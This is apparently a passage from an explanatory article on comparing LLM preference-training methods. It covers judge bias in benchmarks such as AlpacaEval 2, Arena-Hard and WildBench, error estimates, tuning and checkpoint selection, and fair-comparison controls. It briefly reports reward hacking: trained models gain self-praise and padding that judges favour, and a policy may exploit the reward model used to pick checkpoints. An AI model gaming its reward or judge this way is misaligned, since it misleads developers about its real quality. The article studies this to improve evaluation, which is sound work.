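Newer benchmarks correct for more of these biases, but the evidence suggests that the biases remain. Bhaskar and colleagues used GPT-4.1 with a style correction on the second version of Arena-Hard, as well as WildBench, where the judge follows a checklist written for each prompt. GRPO still changed the models' style substantially. On Llama-3.1-8B without written reasoning, responses became 166 words longer on average and gained about seven bullet points. The share ending with an invitation to continue the conversation rose by 18 percentage points, and the share containing self-praise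 (such as promising "a comprehensive response") rose by 11. Correcting for length alone would not remove the benefit of self-praise.

A small human test in the same study did not support WildBench's ranking. This GRPO-trained 8B model scored 33.2 on WildBench, against 16.3 for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but in a blind ranking of responses to 50 WildBench prompts, people preferred the 70B model 60% of the time. The standard error with 50 prompts is about 7 points, so this preference could be chance.

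The verdict also depends on which model's responses serve as the baseline. With WildBench's usual GPT-4 baseline, PPO beat DPO by 23.4 to 14.4 on the same Llama model. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the baseline with Gemini 2.5 Flash, both scored −51.8.

When a benchmark's judge is replaced, new scores also can't be compared with earlier ones, including those for DPO. Yang and colleagues report that the GPT-4 Turbo version behind many AlpacaEval 2 scores is deprecated, so they used GPT-4.1 for their later tests. Their method, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), had a win rate of 25.15% with the old judge and 28.36% with the new one at the same setting. The second set of responses was shorter, so it may have come from a different training run.

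### When is a gain larger than the error?

With the old judge, CPO's 25.15% was 0.55 points above DPO's 24.60%. If each of AlpacaEval 2's 805 comparisons is a simple win or loss, the standard error of a 25% win rate is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 805) = 0.015, or 1.5 percentage points.

If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is about 2.2 points, four times the reported gain of 0.55 points. The test would need roughly 50,000 prompts, rather than 805, for a gain of that size to reach two standard errors.

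This calculation somewhat overstates the error. The judge gives probabilities instead of simple wins and losses, which reduces the error slightly. More importantly, both models respond to the same prompts. If their results on each prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.5 points. But the gain would reach two standard errors only if the correlation were about 0.98, which is implausible for two separately trained models. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates therefore give no good evidence that CPO is better than DPO.

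CPO has stronger support on Arena-Hard, where it scored 32.6 (90% interval 30.7 to 35.0) against DPO's 28.9 (27.2 to 30.4). However, CPO's interval overlaps with that of SimPO, which scored 30.0.

Comparing two models prompt by prompt makes better use of the same test. *Scoring What Matters* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) compares checkpoints by the differences between their scores on shared prompts. If two checkpoints write the same response to a prompt, its score cancels out, so a judge doesn't need to score it. The paper's error estimates treat the judge's first score as fixed, so they leave out how much the score would vary if the judge scored the same response again.

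Error estimates calculated from prompts do not include the variation from training again with a different random seed. A benchmark with a million prompts could measure the difference between two particular models almost perfectly, but a second training run of each method might still give a different ranking.

### Tuning and choosing the checkpoint

Trying more settings for one method gives it an advantage, especially if the developer chooses the best one on the test itself. Yang and colleagues tried seven values of CPO's margin setting on AlpacaEval 2 and used the best, 0.25, for their main results. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the win rate rose and fell within a range of 2.3 points, four times CPO's reported lead over DPO. If seven settings were equally good and each score had an independent error of 1.5 points, the highest score would be about 2 points too high on average. Testing them all on the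 same prompts would reduce this bias but not remove it.

A method can also lose because it was poorly tuned. Bhaskar and colleagues did not tune extensively, and they ran DPO with a beta of 0.1. Qu and colleagues had found DPO much weaker at that value than at 0.01 on a similar Llama model, so part of DPO's deficit in the chat scores above may come from the choice of beta. Ivison and colleagues tuned the two methods more evenly, trying three betas and three learning rates for DPO, and four KL coefficients and several batch sizes and training lengths for PPO. They trained DPO for three passes and PPO for one, because longer PPO runs gave no improvement and sometimes collapsed. Using the same number of passes for both would have been less fair.

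Checkpoint selection raises a similar problem. Lanchantin and colleagues used one reward model to label DPO's pairs, score GRPO's responses and choose the final checkpoint of every run. They chose checkpoints on prompts separate from the test set and adjusted for length. But if a policy learns to exploit the reward model, selecting by that model's scores may favor the checkpoint that exploits it most. This risk may be greater for online training. Choosing checkpoints with a second reward model, trained on different labels, would be safer.

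### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of two losses should keep the following the same for both methods:

- The starting model, including any fine-tuning, and the prompts.
- The preference labels, and any reward model trained from them.
- The source of the responses. If one method trains online, the other should too, or the study should run both methods both ways.
- The effort spent on tuning, measured in trials or GPU-hours. Using the same beta or learning rate is not enough.
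- The rule for choosing a checkpoint, applied to prompts outside the test by a judge that did not supply the training reward.
- The test prompts, sampling settings, judge and baseline responses.

A comparison should also train each method with several seeds, use judges from different developers, and include some tests with checkable answers. The extra judging costs little compared with training. Li and colleagues put one Arena-Hard evaluation at about $20 and one AlpacaEval 2 evaluation at about $10.

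A comparison of offline DPO with GRPO usually can't hold both labels and compute equal. With the same number of labels, GRPO will normally use far more compute. With the same compute, the DPO run can include more tuning, a larger model or more preference pairs. A developer with a fixed set of human labels needs the equal-label comparison, and one with a fixed number of GPUs needs the equal-compute comparison.
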